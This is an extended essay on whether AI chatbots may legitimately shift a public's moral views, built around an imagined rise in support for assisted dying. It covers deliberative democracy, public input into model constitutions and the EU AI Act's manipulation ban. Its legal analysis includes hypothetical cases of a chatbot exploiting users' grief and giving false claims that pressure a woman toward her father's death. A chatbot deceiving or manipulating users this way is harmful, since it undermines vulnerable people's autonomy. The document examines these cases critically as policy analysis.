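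Internal plurality avoids sorting by having one model present several outlooks to everyone. The same chatbot would tell the woman whose father is dying why some people would respect his wish and why others would not. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes judging such answers by whether people on both sides approve of them and concludes that companies could build models that keep the trust of people who disagree.

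Current models do this unevenly. In the test The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides of political questions 57% of the time and only a left-leaning answer the other 43%. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that even the best models often settled on a single judgment on the dilemmas that divided people most. Instructions can help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to avoid clichés or the obvious answer, the most common idea became less dominant, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

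Even if a model did this well, one company would still choose which outlooks to include and how to describe them. The model's accounts of a religious objection to assisted dying and of the secular reply would also not be independent, since the same training produced both. A newspaper group can give two of its papers separate editors, but there is no real equivalent within a single model.

### Diversity that would satisfy both arguments

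The power argument requires separately controlled companies, none so large that the others can't check it. The evidence argument requires sources that make different mistakes because they learned from different material or people. Building chatbots to take opposite sides would not meet that second requirement. Such a chatbot's arguments might be worth hearing, but its verdict would not be evidence, just as the agreement of Song and colleagues' scripted agents is not.

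Both arguments also require people to use more than one source. Ofcom recognises this by asking what people consume as well as what is available. The best arrangement would probably combine the two remedies. Several independent companies would train their models in different ways, and each model would fairly present views opposed to its own answers. People who used only one chatbot would still see the opposing case, and people who used several would learn something from whether the chatbots agreed.

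Independent sources need not be AI models. If five models have errors correlated at 0.8, adding a sixth like them raises the effective number of sources from 1.19 to 1.20. Adding an equally reliable adviser whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.19, if the user weighted the advice properly. The woman's brother or her father's doctor might come close to this, unless they had consulted the same chatbots.

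## What do theories of deliberative democracy require?

When the woman whose father is dying talks to her brother, she is talking to someone who can vote on the law and may one day need it himself, and each can change the other's mind. Deliberative democrats think that exchanges like this give public opinion its authority. In their view, winning a vote is not enough to make a law legitimate. The people who must obey it also need reasons they can accept and a fair chance to dispute them. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, explains that citizens who justify laws to one another can see themselves as joint authors of those laws, and that without this justification the losing side is simply coerced.

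A change in moral views can lead to a law. A 12-point rise in support for assisted dying could easily do so, and the law's opponents would then have to live under it.

### Habermas's conditions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of a fair exchange. He argued that valid norms are those that everyone concerned could agree to as participants in a discussion (Habermas 1998). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues 2003) lists his conditions for such a discussion. Any competent person may take part, make and criticise claims, and express needs, and no one may use coercion to stop them. Participants should also give reasons, show respect, consider the common good, look for agreement and be sincere.

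The right to take part belongs to people whom the norm affects. A chatbot will never need an assisted death or have to carry one out, so its agreement is not required and would not make the norm more legitimate. It is more like an adviser to the participants. But a campaigner who talked to 20 people a day would reach 7,300 in a year, while ChatGPT talks to more people than that every minute. Newspapers have long had a similar advantage over campaigners, but anyone can read what a newspaper tells its readers and reply to it, which is not true of private conversations with a chatbot.

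AI may also affect who wants to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in running a public discussion, such as fact-checking, and randomly attributed each task to AI or to people. Respondents were less interested in joining when AI did the work, especially if they thought AI was risky. The experiment measured stated interest rather than attendance, but it suggests that organisers who use AI could lose the people who most distrust it.

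Users can question a chatbot at length and may even get it to change its answer, but the next user still gets the default answer. In a public meeting, a good objection changes what everyone else hears. Habermas also wanted participants to be able to challenge the rules of the discussion, but users can't challenge a model's training. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) makes a related recommendation about software that supports public deliberation. It suggests that when much is at stake, organisers should perhaps prefer other algorithms to language models, even if those algorithms work less well.

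Chatbots do best on the requirement that deliberation be free from coercion, because they rarely threaten anyone and a user can end the conversation. The sincerity requirement is harder to apply because nobody knows whether a chatbot has views it could misreport. A workable substitute would be to ask whether the reasons it gives actually produce its answer, and whether its developer has an undisclosed aim.

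### Reasons that others could accept

Rawls held that citizens arguing about basic laws should offer reasons that they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this requirement reciprocity. A believer may oppose assisted dying because she thinks God forbids it, but to justify a ban to everyone she would also need a reason such as the pressure that legal assisted dying might put on frail patients.

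A chatbot could probably produce such reasons better than most people. But reciprocity also involves restraint between people who have power over one another. The believer and her secular neighbour each accept limits on how they may justify laws to the other. A chatbot has no vote to use against either of them, so it gives nothing up by choosing its reasons carefully.

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls applied the requirement to officials and candidates for office when they deal with fundamental political questions, and not to what he called the background culture, which includes churches, universities and clubs. The woman's conversation about her father is closer to the background culture. If she is Catholic, she may want to know what the Church teaches, and a chatbot would serve her badly if it left this out because others could not accept it. A minister's adviser who uses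 the same chatbot to draft a speech on the assisted dying bill does need reasons that all citizens could accept, so no single default suits them both.

### Scoring a debate

Steenbergen and colleagues turned most of Habermas's conditions into a scoring system, the Discourse Quality Index. Coders take each speech that makes a demand and score it on seven items:

- whether the speaker could talk without disruptive interruptions
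- how fully the speaker justified the demand
- whether the speaker appealed to the common good or to the interests of particular groups
- respect for the groups the policy would help
- respect for other people's demands
- respect for counterarguments
- whether the speaker proposed a compromise

The index scores the justification for a demand 0 if the speaker gives no reason, 1 if the reason has no clear link to the demand, 2 if there is one complete argument, and 3 if there are two or more. Two coders tested the index on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments (91.5%). All 56 speeches scored 0 for compromise. The index leaves out sincerity because coders cannot observe what a politician really wants. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research using the index has not established what score counts as good deliberation.

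A slanted chatbot could score very well on this index by giving several complete arguments, speaking respectfully of everyone and describing the other side's case kindly. Because the index scores one speech at a time, it would not show that millions of people had heard the same consideration first.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found that polite discussion can hide a lack of real disagreement. In 1,320 discussions, groups of five AI agents debated topics from 12 citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet to consider a policy. The agents averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure based on the Discourse Quality Index, compared with 2.98 for people in an earlier European deliberation. But the agents began with about a third of the diversity of views in the human assemblies, and they rarely defended incompatible positions.

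Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the considerations also agree, to the same extent, about what to do. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the considerations and another between their rankings of the policies. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

If a pair's views on the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the pair scores 0.2. Two people who disagree about everything can still score well if their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the considerations. The index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The AI groups gained only about 0.03 when given detailed instructions on how to deliberate, and their scores fell on some ethically contested topics, such as begging. The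 models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better.

This index also has a limitation, because it would give a perfect score to a country where a chatbot had given everyone identical views. Both correlations would be 1 for every pair. Flechtner therefore measures diversity separately.

### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed another way to study deliberation, the deliberative poll. It measures what a representative sample of the public thinks before and after a balanced discussion, rather than scoring speeches. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on one called America in One Room. In September 2019 the researchers brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.

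Participants received briefing materials, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave arguments for and against 47 proposals. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed. No one asked them to reach a consensus. They gave their final answers in confidential questionnaires, which should reduce the pressure to follow the group. A control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending.

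Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58% to 75%. Republican support for continuing to protect people brought to the country illegally as children rose from 36% to 61%. But Democrats moved to the right on zero-emission vehicles, with their average support for requiring them falling from 6.9 to 6.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Opinions in the control group barely changed.

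Fishkin and colleagues also report that people who started at 0 or 10 on the most divisive proposals became more moderate. This is weaker evidence, because regression to the mean would have moved some of them toward the middle even without deliberation.

In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all. If so, discussion with other citizens contributes something that a good briefing doesn't.

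### Deliberation as a benchmark

A deliberative poll could help assess the rise in support for assisted dying in the imagined country. If support had gone from 50% to 62%, researchers could bring together a representative sample for a weekend of balanced discussion, like the one in Dallas, and then measure its support for assisted dying. A result of 64% would suggest that the public had moved towards what people conclude after such discussion. A result of 52% would suggest that discussion reverses most of the rise. A sample of 526 has a margin of error of about four points, which is small enough to distinguish these results but too large to judge a shift of one or two points.

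Ideally, researchers would hold such a poll before chatbots became popular, since participants recruited five years later would already have been influenced by them. A later poll could include many people who rarely use chatbots. If their views differed widely from those of regular users after the same discussions, the benchmark would be hard to trust.

Different results from equally careful polls would also count against it. If one team's briefing materials led to 45% support and another's led to 65%, the public would have no single conclusion to move towards. So would evidence that participants were responding mainly to the people around them rather than to arguments. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* is fairly reassuring on this second point. Participants discussed American fiscal policy in randomly assigned small groups, and their views changed in ways that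 looked more like persuasion than like groups driving themselves to extremes. But participants' final views still depended partly on which group they were in.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark measures where opinion ended up, not how it got there. If deliberation leads to 64%, a rise to 62% passes and a fall to 38% fails, even if the chatbots influenced people in the same way in both cases. A company could hold a deliberative poll, adjust its chatbot's default until public opinion matched the result, and pass without the wider public having debated the question. The benchmark is therefore useful evidence about whether a new view would survive discussion, but it can't show that the view came about legitimately.

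### People who were not in the room

Lafont, a political philosopher, objects to letting groups like the one in Dallas make decisions for everyone else. Supporters say that such a group mirrors the public and also filters out ill-considered opinions. Lafont replies that the filtering makes the group unrepresentative. The participants resemble the public when they arrive, but they learn and change so much that they no longer do by the time they leave. If they then disagree with the public, they cannot claim to speak for it.

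An absent citizen also cannot assume that she would have sided with the group's majority, since the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Lafont concludes that the better opinions of a few do not bind people who have not been persuaded of them. She still sees a use for deliberative polls, because a minority of citizens can point to a surprising result and ask the majority to reconsider.

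Only the people in Dallas changed their minds, whereas AI has changed the minds of a large part of the public in the imagined country, so a new law would have real majority support. But its opponents would still deserve an answer to their concerns, and supporters who formed their views in private conversations with a chatbot may never have heard those concerns from anyone who held them.

Lafont's account of deference applies even more directly to chatbots. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) distinguishes three ways deference can be blind. It is informationally blind if a person knows nothing about the subject, reflectively blind if she has no reason for choosing the adviser, and politically blind if she has no reason to expect the adviser's decision to match the one she would reach herself after informed reflection. Lafont objects mainly to political blindness, and thinks that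 freely choosing to defer does not remove it. A person who freely let a dictator decide everything would still not be governing herself.

When the woman asks a chatbot which drugs might control her father's pain, she can reasonably expect to agree with an accurate answer once she understands it, even if she knows nothing about drugs. If she then lets the chatbot decide how she should vote on assisted dying, she has no such assurance, because even a well-informed and highly rated chatbot may weigh life against choice quite differently from her. Published accounts of chatbots' leanings would help her choose one that shares her values. But she would still owe her opponents a reason for the law, and they could not be expected to accept "the chatbot recommended it" as a reason.

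### Who sounds reasonable?

Critics have long argued that deliberative standards favour people who are good at arguing. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) observes that deliberation depends on language and can therefore reinforce existing inequalities of power. On the Discourse Quality Index, for example, a man who tells a meeting how his mother died, and says that nobody else should have to die that way, may score only 1 out of 3 for justification, because the coding rules give that score to a demand supported only by an illustration. A lobbyist who makes two well-constructed arguments scores 3, even though the man may have told the meeting more about what is at stake.

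Some researchers now count storytelling and emotion as forms of deliberation. Puschmann (2026), in *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?*, used a language model to look for both in 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. Public speakers were more civil and rational, while other users engaged more with one another and showed more humour, anger and incivility. Which group seems to deliberate better therefore depends on which of these qualities researchers measure.

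Chatbots could reduce the disadvantage by helping people translate or organise what they want to say. The man could ask for help with his speech and be taken more seriously. But the chatbot might replace the story of his mother with two tidy arguments of its own. If it did the same for everyone, the participants would sound more equal, but less of what they said would be their own. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) similarly warns that language models can flatten disagreement.

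### Can one reason publicly with a machine?

Some would say that a private conversation with a chatbot, however good, is not public reasoning. Whether they are right depends partly on what deliberation means. The political theorist Robert Goodin defined it as weighing reasons for and against a course of action, which a person can do alone. Fishkin and colleagues add that the weighing should happen in civil discussion among people with diverse views. A private conversation with a chatbot does not meet their definition, nor does it provide the joint judgment among equals that Owen and Smith value.

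An AI system called the Habermas Machine drafts a statement for a group, asks members to rate it, and revises it in response. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators. Flechtner objects that this preference doesn't show whether participants worked through their differences or the AI merely found wording that nobody minded. For example, members could approve the same sentence on assisted dying without learning why the others disagreed.

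People may also reason better when they have to face others. Fishkin and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people care more about accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments to others. A chatbot user can stop as soon as she hears something she likes, and nobody will ask her to defend it.

Private conversation still has value. People have always thought things over alone or with a friend before speaking in public, and theorists who judge the deliberative system as a whole include such talk in it. The woman might use a chatbot to work out what she thinks and then explain it to her brother, who could object that she has forgotten how often their father changes his mind. Her private reasoning would then be part of a shared discussion. If she only tells a pollster that she supports assisted dying, her opinion counts towards the 12 points, but nobody has had a chance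 to answer her reasons.

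## Who may decide the moral leanings of widely used models?

The woman and her brother can argue with each other about assisted dying, but neither has any say in how the chatbot leans. A few people at the company that trained it decided that, perhaps without meaning to. Supporters of democratic authorization object to this even if every conversation is fair. They think that whoever sets a default that shapes millions of people's moral views holds a public power, and that the people subject to that power must give permission for it through a fair procedure that also lets them withdraw it.

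AI companies accept part of this argument. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot to behave, the company says so many people message Claude that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Most people think that those who make policy for a whole country should be accountable to its people.

### Power that nobody checks

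The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of what is wrong with unchecked power. If a kind master never interferes with a slave's choices, the slave is still not free, because the master could start giving unwelcome orders tomorrow. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control. His account is called republican after the Roman republic, where being free meant having no master. A state can tax and police its citizens without dominating them if they control it, for instance through elections and courts.

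On this account, the three companies' good intentions are not enough. Even if many users approve of the extra weight the chatbots give to patients' wishes, any of the companies could reverse its default overnight, and users could not stop the change and might not notice it.

The argument has a gap. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including fixing the agenda and shaping beliefs by non-rational means, but he does not count offering someone reasons. A chatbot that gives accurate information, and the opposing case to anyone who asks, may therefore not be interfering with anyone. A republican can reply that domination depends on what the company could do, and it could easily start to manipulate. But a doctor could also start lying to her patients, and few people would say she dominates them. The difference is that a medical board can strike her off and a court can make her pay damages.

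The argument shows that power over models' defaults needs a check, but not that the check must be democratic. The case for a democratic check is that, while medical boards enforce standards that doctors and patients largely share, no group of experts is accepted as the authority on how much a patient's wishes should count against the protection of life.

### Are people free to leave?

The rival view is that developers need no more permission than publishers or churches do. A church may spend centuries trying to change a nation's morals without first winning a vote, because people who dislike its sermons don't have to attend. Requiring permission could also be dangerous, since a government that licensed moral advice would be tempted to approve only the advice it liked. These arguments are probably decisive for a chatbot that openly takes a side, such as one that a Catholic publisher trains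 on Church teaching and advertises as Catholic.

The argument that people can go elsewhere is weaker for general-purpose chatbots. People can switch between them, but switching protects someone from a moral lean only if she knows about it and can find a chatbot without it. A churchgoer knows she is hearing a sermon, and the church across the road may preach a different one. Suppose, though, that a woman whose father is dying asks a chatbot for advice without knowing that it leans, and the other two chatbots available to her lean the same way. She could stop using chatbots, but the hospital might still use one to draft the advice it gives her.

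Leaving also doesn't stop the chatbots from influencing other people. If a tenth of users learned of the lean and quit, the other nine-tenths would still be exposed to it and might vote for a law that those who quit would have to obey. The same is true when a church converts a majority, so this does not prove that companies need permission. But it does mean the freedom to leave cannot resolve every complaint about a default.

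### Asking a thousand people

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Liao and colleagues report in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, although they screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

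A statement needed more than a simple majority to become a rule. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300. If 98% of A and 60% of B support a statement, about 87% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.59. A statement that 87% of each group supports scores 0.76. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule. The researchers set the cut-off to produce 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length.

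About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. It seemed to decline political questions more often, but the two models did not measurably differ in how close they were to conservative opinion relative to liberal opinion.

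This method is good at finding what people already agree on, so it would be little help with assisted dying. A rule that chatbots should put patients' wishes first might win 80% of one group and 30% of the other, which gives a score of 0.24. That rule and its opposite would both fail, so the constitution would contain neither, and the chatbot would get its lean from the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left it to the model to choose between conflicting principles. People's disagreement about assisted dying is mostly about how to weigh such principles.

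For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen and explained the rankings, but participants did not propose rules for the company to adopt directly. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches participants' views, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

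Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to change rules that had more authority within the Spec. Some internal review was reasonable, since participants judged answers one at a time and might not have considered whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to them and asked again. It never checked the final proposals with participants, and it concedes that a process with so many automated steps may not be legitimate enough.

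### The documents of 2026

OpenAI continued this work in January 2026 by releasing CoVal, a collection of about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, many of them written by participants. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted an answer without moral commentary, while others wanted it to point out men's power over women. A condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoVal* that this version often reflects the dominant views. Outsiders can use the data to measure how far a model departs from what participants wanted, but OpenAI has no obligation to close the gap. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help to improve.

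In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution with a much longer one, which is the final authority on its vision for Claude. According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. It has since held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution, according to *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One discussion, about mentors, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments, and misbehaviour fell in several internal tests. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI.

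In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) praises the seriousness of Anthropic's new constitution but argues that publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. He also complains that Anthropic ignored its own experiment in public participation. This second complaint is slightly overstated, because Anthropic had earlier taken a principle on disability from the experiment for its Claude 3 models, and the 2026 text asks for the even-handedness that the public's version stressed. But this resemblance doesn't mean that the public authorized the text, since Anthropic could have left even-handedness out.

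The table compares the efforts on four marks of authorization: whether the people affected were included, whether their input had a real effect, whether the decision-makers must answer to them, and whether the people affected can withdraw their permission.

| Effort | Inclusion | Real effect | Accountability | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Broad within one country | Strong on a research model, slight on the product | Open data, but no duty to act on it | None |
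| OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) | Many countries, but few people in most | Some changes to the Model Spec | Published account, but internal reviewers decided | None |
| CoVal (2026) | Mostly the same participants | Helps to measure gaps | Outsiders can check the data | None |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | Experts and invited groups | Directly shapes training | Published text, but Anthropic decides | None |

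The public can indirectly revoke a company's authority over its model's moral leanings, because legislatures can regulate these companies, and Anthropic accepts that it must comply. But passing a law is a slow way to object to how a chatbot ranks its considerations. Anthropic's constitution also includes a test for judging attempts to gain or use power, based on fair process, transparency and accountability. The company does fairly well on the first two, since its users chose its product and it publishes its intentions. On accountability, courts and the press can check Anthropic, but the people its defaults affect cannot vote out its decision-makers.

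### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for it to follow, suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. These standards would replace the goal of satisfying people's preferences, which is how developers usually describe alignment. Preferences change, conflict and depend on social pressure.

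They suggest what some of those standards might be. A good assistant does not presume to know what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's interests as well as hers.

This fits the woman's case well. She and an opponent of assisted dying may never agree about her father, but they could agree that an assistant should not push her either way, much as two sides in a court case can agree on what a good interpreter does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that the change would be smaller than it sounds, because people who rate chatbots' answers during training already judge them against standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not just by their own preferences.

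The proposal is less convincing when people can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could then use standards people would hypothetically accept. The developer would probably have to work out what those standards are. It may behave very well by following rules it thinks everyone would accept, but nobody has authorized it to choose them.

They also argue that disagreement does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each group can run its own. A chatbot's career advice usually meets that condition, but its advice on assisted dying may not if it leads enough users to support a law that binds everyone.

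### The minority's conscience

One objection to authorization is that a majority has no right to steer a minority's conscience. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Anthropic's public exercise as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. If 62% of a country supports assisted dying, a vote could make chatbots favor it, which the other 38% would see as encouraging murder. Many constitutions stop majorities from establishing a church for much the same reason.

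Supporters of authorization can reply that a vote need not follow simple majority rule. Huang and colleagues' scoring method gives a large minority something close to a veto. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. If the 700 people in group A included 30 members of a small religious community, all 30 could reject a statement and agreement in that group could still reach 96%.

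Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, who may also know most about its harms. For assisted dying, they include dying patients who want the choice and disabled people who fear pressure to take it. Giving both groups extra weight would get their views considered, but it would not produce a moral leaning that both could accept. The objection therefore succeeds against letting a majority choose a model's leaning, but not against every kind of public control.

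### A public the model has already shaped

People who have used a chatbot for years may also approve of its default moral leanings because it changed their views. That approval would carry less weight under Bernard Williams's principle about power that produces its own acceptance. The companies' procedures do little to address this problem. OpenAI used a model to interpret its Spec, Anthropic consulted earlier versions of Claude, and Huang and colleagues' screening excluded the people whom chatbots were least likely to have influenced. The screening mattered little in 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long, but would matter more now.

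Every electorate is influenced by the institutions it votes on. State schools, for example, teach future voters about the state, but elections still have authority because critics can organise and win. A country could protect critics' chance of winning a vote on chatbots by including people who rarely use them, having people rather than chatbots prepare the arguments for both sides, and making permission expire unless voters renewed it. These measures, and especially holding the vote early, would reduce chatbots' influence on the result but not eliminate it.

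### Which public should decide?

People in many countries use the same models, and no existing electorate matches those users. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules American adults chose probably would not reflect the views of other publics. OpenAI's sample was more international, but about a third of its participants lived in the United States, and the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. Abiri calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit", because no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles that govern AI behaviour.

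A worldwide vote would let a few populous countries decide for everyone else. Letting each country decide for its own residents is more practical, since countries already have their own laws and debates on assisted dying. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. But national control would let an authoritarian government authorize a chatbot that discouraged dissent and claim that its people had agreed. National decisions are therefore legitimate only where people can campaign against them and reverse them. Elsewhere, international rules or companies willing to refuse government demands would need to protect people.

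### Authorizing limits and leaving the direction open

These objections are strongest when the public chooses which way chatbots lean. The public could instead limit how companies influence moral views, whatever the direction. Election law does something similar when it restricts secret donations without deciding who should win.

Such limits might require a company to publish its chatbot's measured lean, have the chatbot present both sides of contested moral questions without being asked, and announce changes to its defaults in advance. A regulator could also limit how far a default moved opinion, compared with a version that gave both sides equal space. A limit of 2 percentage points would rule out a default that raised or lowered support for assisted dying by 5 points.

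Even these limits are not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide what the balanced version contains and which questions count as contested. But people can agree that a question is contested more easily than they can agree on its answer. For example, many supporters and opponents of assisted dying would accept that the other side disagrees in good faith.

Anthropic's constitution already contains limits of this kind. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no moral consensus. Businesses that build on Claude can have it argue one side for some purposes, such as debate practice, and Anthropic can rewrite the rules at any time. Public authorization would turn these limits into duties that a company could not drop on its own.

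The body that enforced these standards would need to be independent of the government of the day. In February 2026, as Abiri recounts, the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Abiri concludes that public institutions, not a company's leaders, should settle such questions. But the episode is also a reason not to let ministers choose a chatbot's moral defaults. Something like an independent electoral commission would be safer.

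Revoking permission would also have to be practical. If the only penalty were to shut down a chatbot that half the country used, regulators would be unlikely to impose it. They could instead require the company to switch to the balanced version until it regained permission. Users would keep the service, though the switch would not undo any influence the old default had already had.

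## Does the law on manipulation cover changes in values?

The law forbids some manipulation by AI, but very little of that law would apply to the 12-point rise in support for assisted dying in the imagined country. Lawmakers have mostly tried to stop companies from tricking people into harmful decisions, such as bad purchases, but someone whose moral views gradually change may never make a decision of that kind.

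### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The closest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of these are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
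4. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets each element. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

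**Techniques.** Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The European Commission includes subliminal influence on how people form values and opinions. It also counts misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. A chatbot that always mentions the patient's wishes first does something a little similar, but its users can read the whole answer. Manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

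The ban applies even if nobody intends the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also says. A system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because people rate manipulative answers more highly. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm.

**Distortion and impairment.** The European Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour, usually assessed for the average member of the affected group. It accepts that impairment can concern how people form opinions and beliefs. It also thinks people need to know how an AI might affect their behaviour to make an informed decision, which counts against a company that doesn't disclose its chatbot's lean. It is harder to show a large enough effect. In the earlier calculation, one conversation per adult raised support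 by 0.6 points even if chatbots caused the entire rise, so no single conversation would seriously impair the average user's judgment.

The manipulation must lead to **a different decision**. Coming to support assisted dying may not count as one, though voting for it does. Opinion surveys can't prove causation, but the law requires only a plausible causal link, which is easier to show.

**Significant harm.** The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main types. Wider harm to society can add to these, and a regulator should consider how many people a system affects and whether the damage can be undone. But the effect on each individual must be material and significant, which excludes most diffuse influence.

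### Three cases under the ban

Three cases make the elements easier to compare. In the first, the three companies' defaults lean towards patients' wishes, as before, and nobody planned the effect. In the second, one company secretly instructs its chatbot to exploit users' tiredness and grief to raise support for assisted dying. In the third, a chatbot makes false claims to an exhausted woman about her father's pain, and so persuades her to press him to end his life.

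| Element | Unplanned default | Secret campaign | Pressure on one family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Distortion and impairment | Probably too slight | Possibly | Yes |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Hard to say | Possibly, such as a vote | Yes |
| Significant harm | Only if the new view leads to harm | Only if the new view leads to harm | Yes, her father could die |

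The ban works well in the third case. It may fail in the second, where a company deliberately manipulates a whole country's values, because the company could argue that no one has suffered significant harm. A regulator could reply that a law on assisted dying will lead to deaths. But supporters of such a law think it spares patients suffering, so the regulator would have to take a side on assisted dying to decide whether the campaign was harmful. If the campaign had reduced support for the law instead, the regulator would have to decide whether leaving patients in pain was the greater harm.

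Whether the law bans a manipulative technique can depend heavily on the result. In one of the European Commission's own examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission would allow it because the benefits to users' health outweigh some temporary discomfort. A company that used the same techniques to make people start smoking would presumably break the law. Weighing results is a reasonable way to decide what to ban, but it does not test whether people changed in an acceptable way.

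The ban also does not apply to what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A lawful persuader explains what the AI system is for and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to judge for themselves. Consent can matter too, so a language-learning app could use subliminal techniques on users who had freely agreed to them. The three companies give accurate information but do not disclose the lean, so they do not fully meet the description of lawful persuasion. That does not make their chatbots illegal, because a regulator would still have to prove every element of the ban.

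A court could read the bans more broadly than this. The European Commission wants regulators to consider indirect and systemic effects when they assess harm, and a judge might treat the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself. But the Commission also recommends interpreting the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

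### People the Act treats as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these people may already be less able to protect themselves.

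This ban could protect the father if he is old or disabled and a chatbot exploits that. It probably would not protect his grieving daughter. The Commission excludes loneliness and personal grievances from the third category because anyone can experience them, and grief seems similar. Exploiting her grief could still break the first ban.

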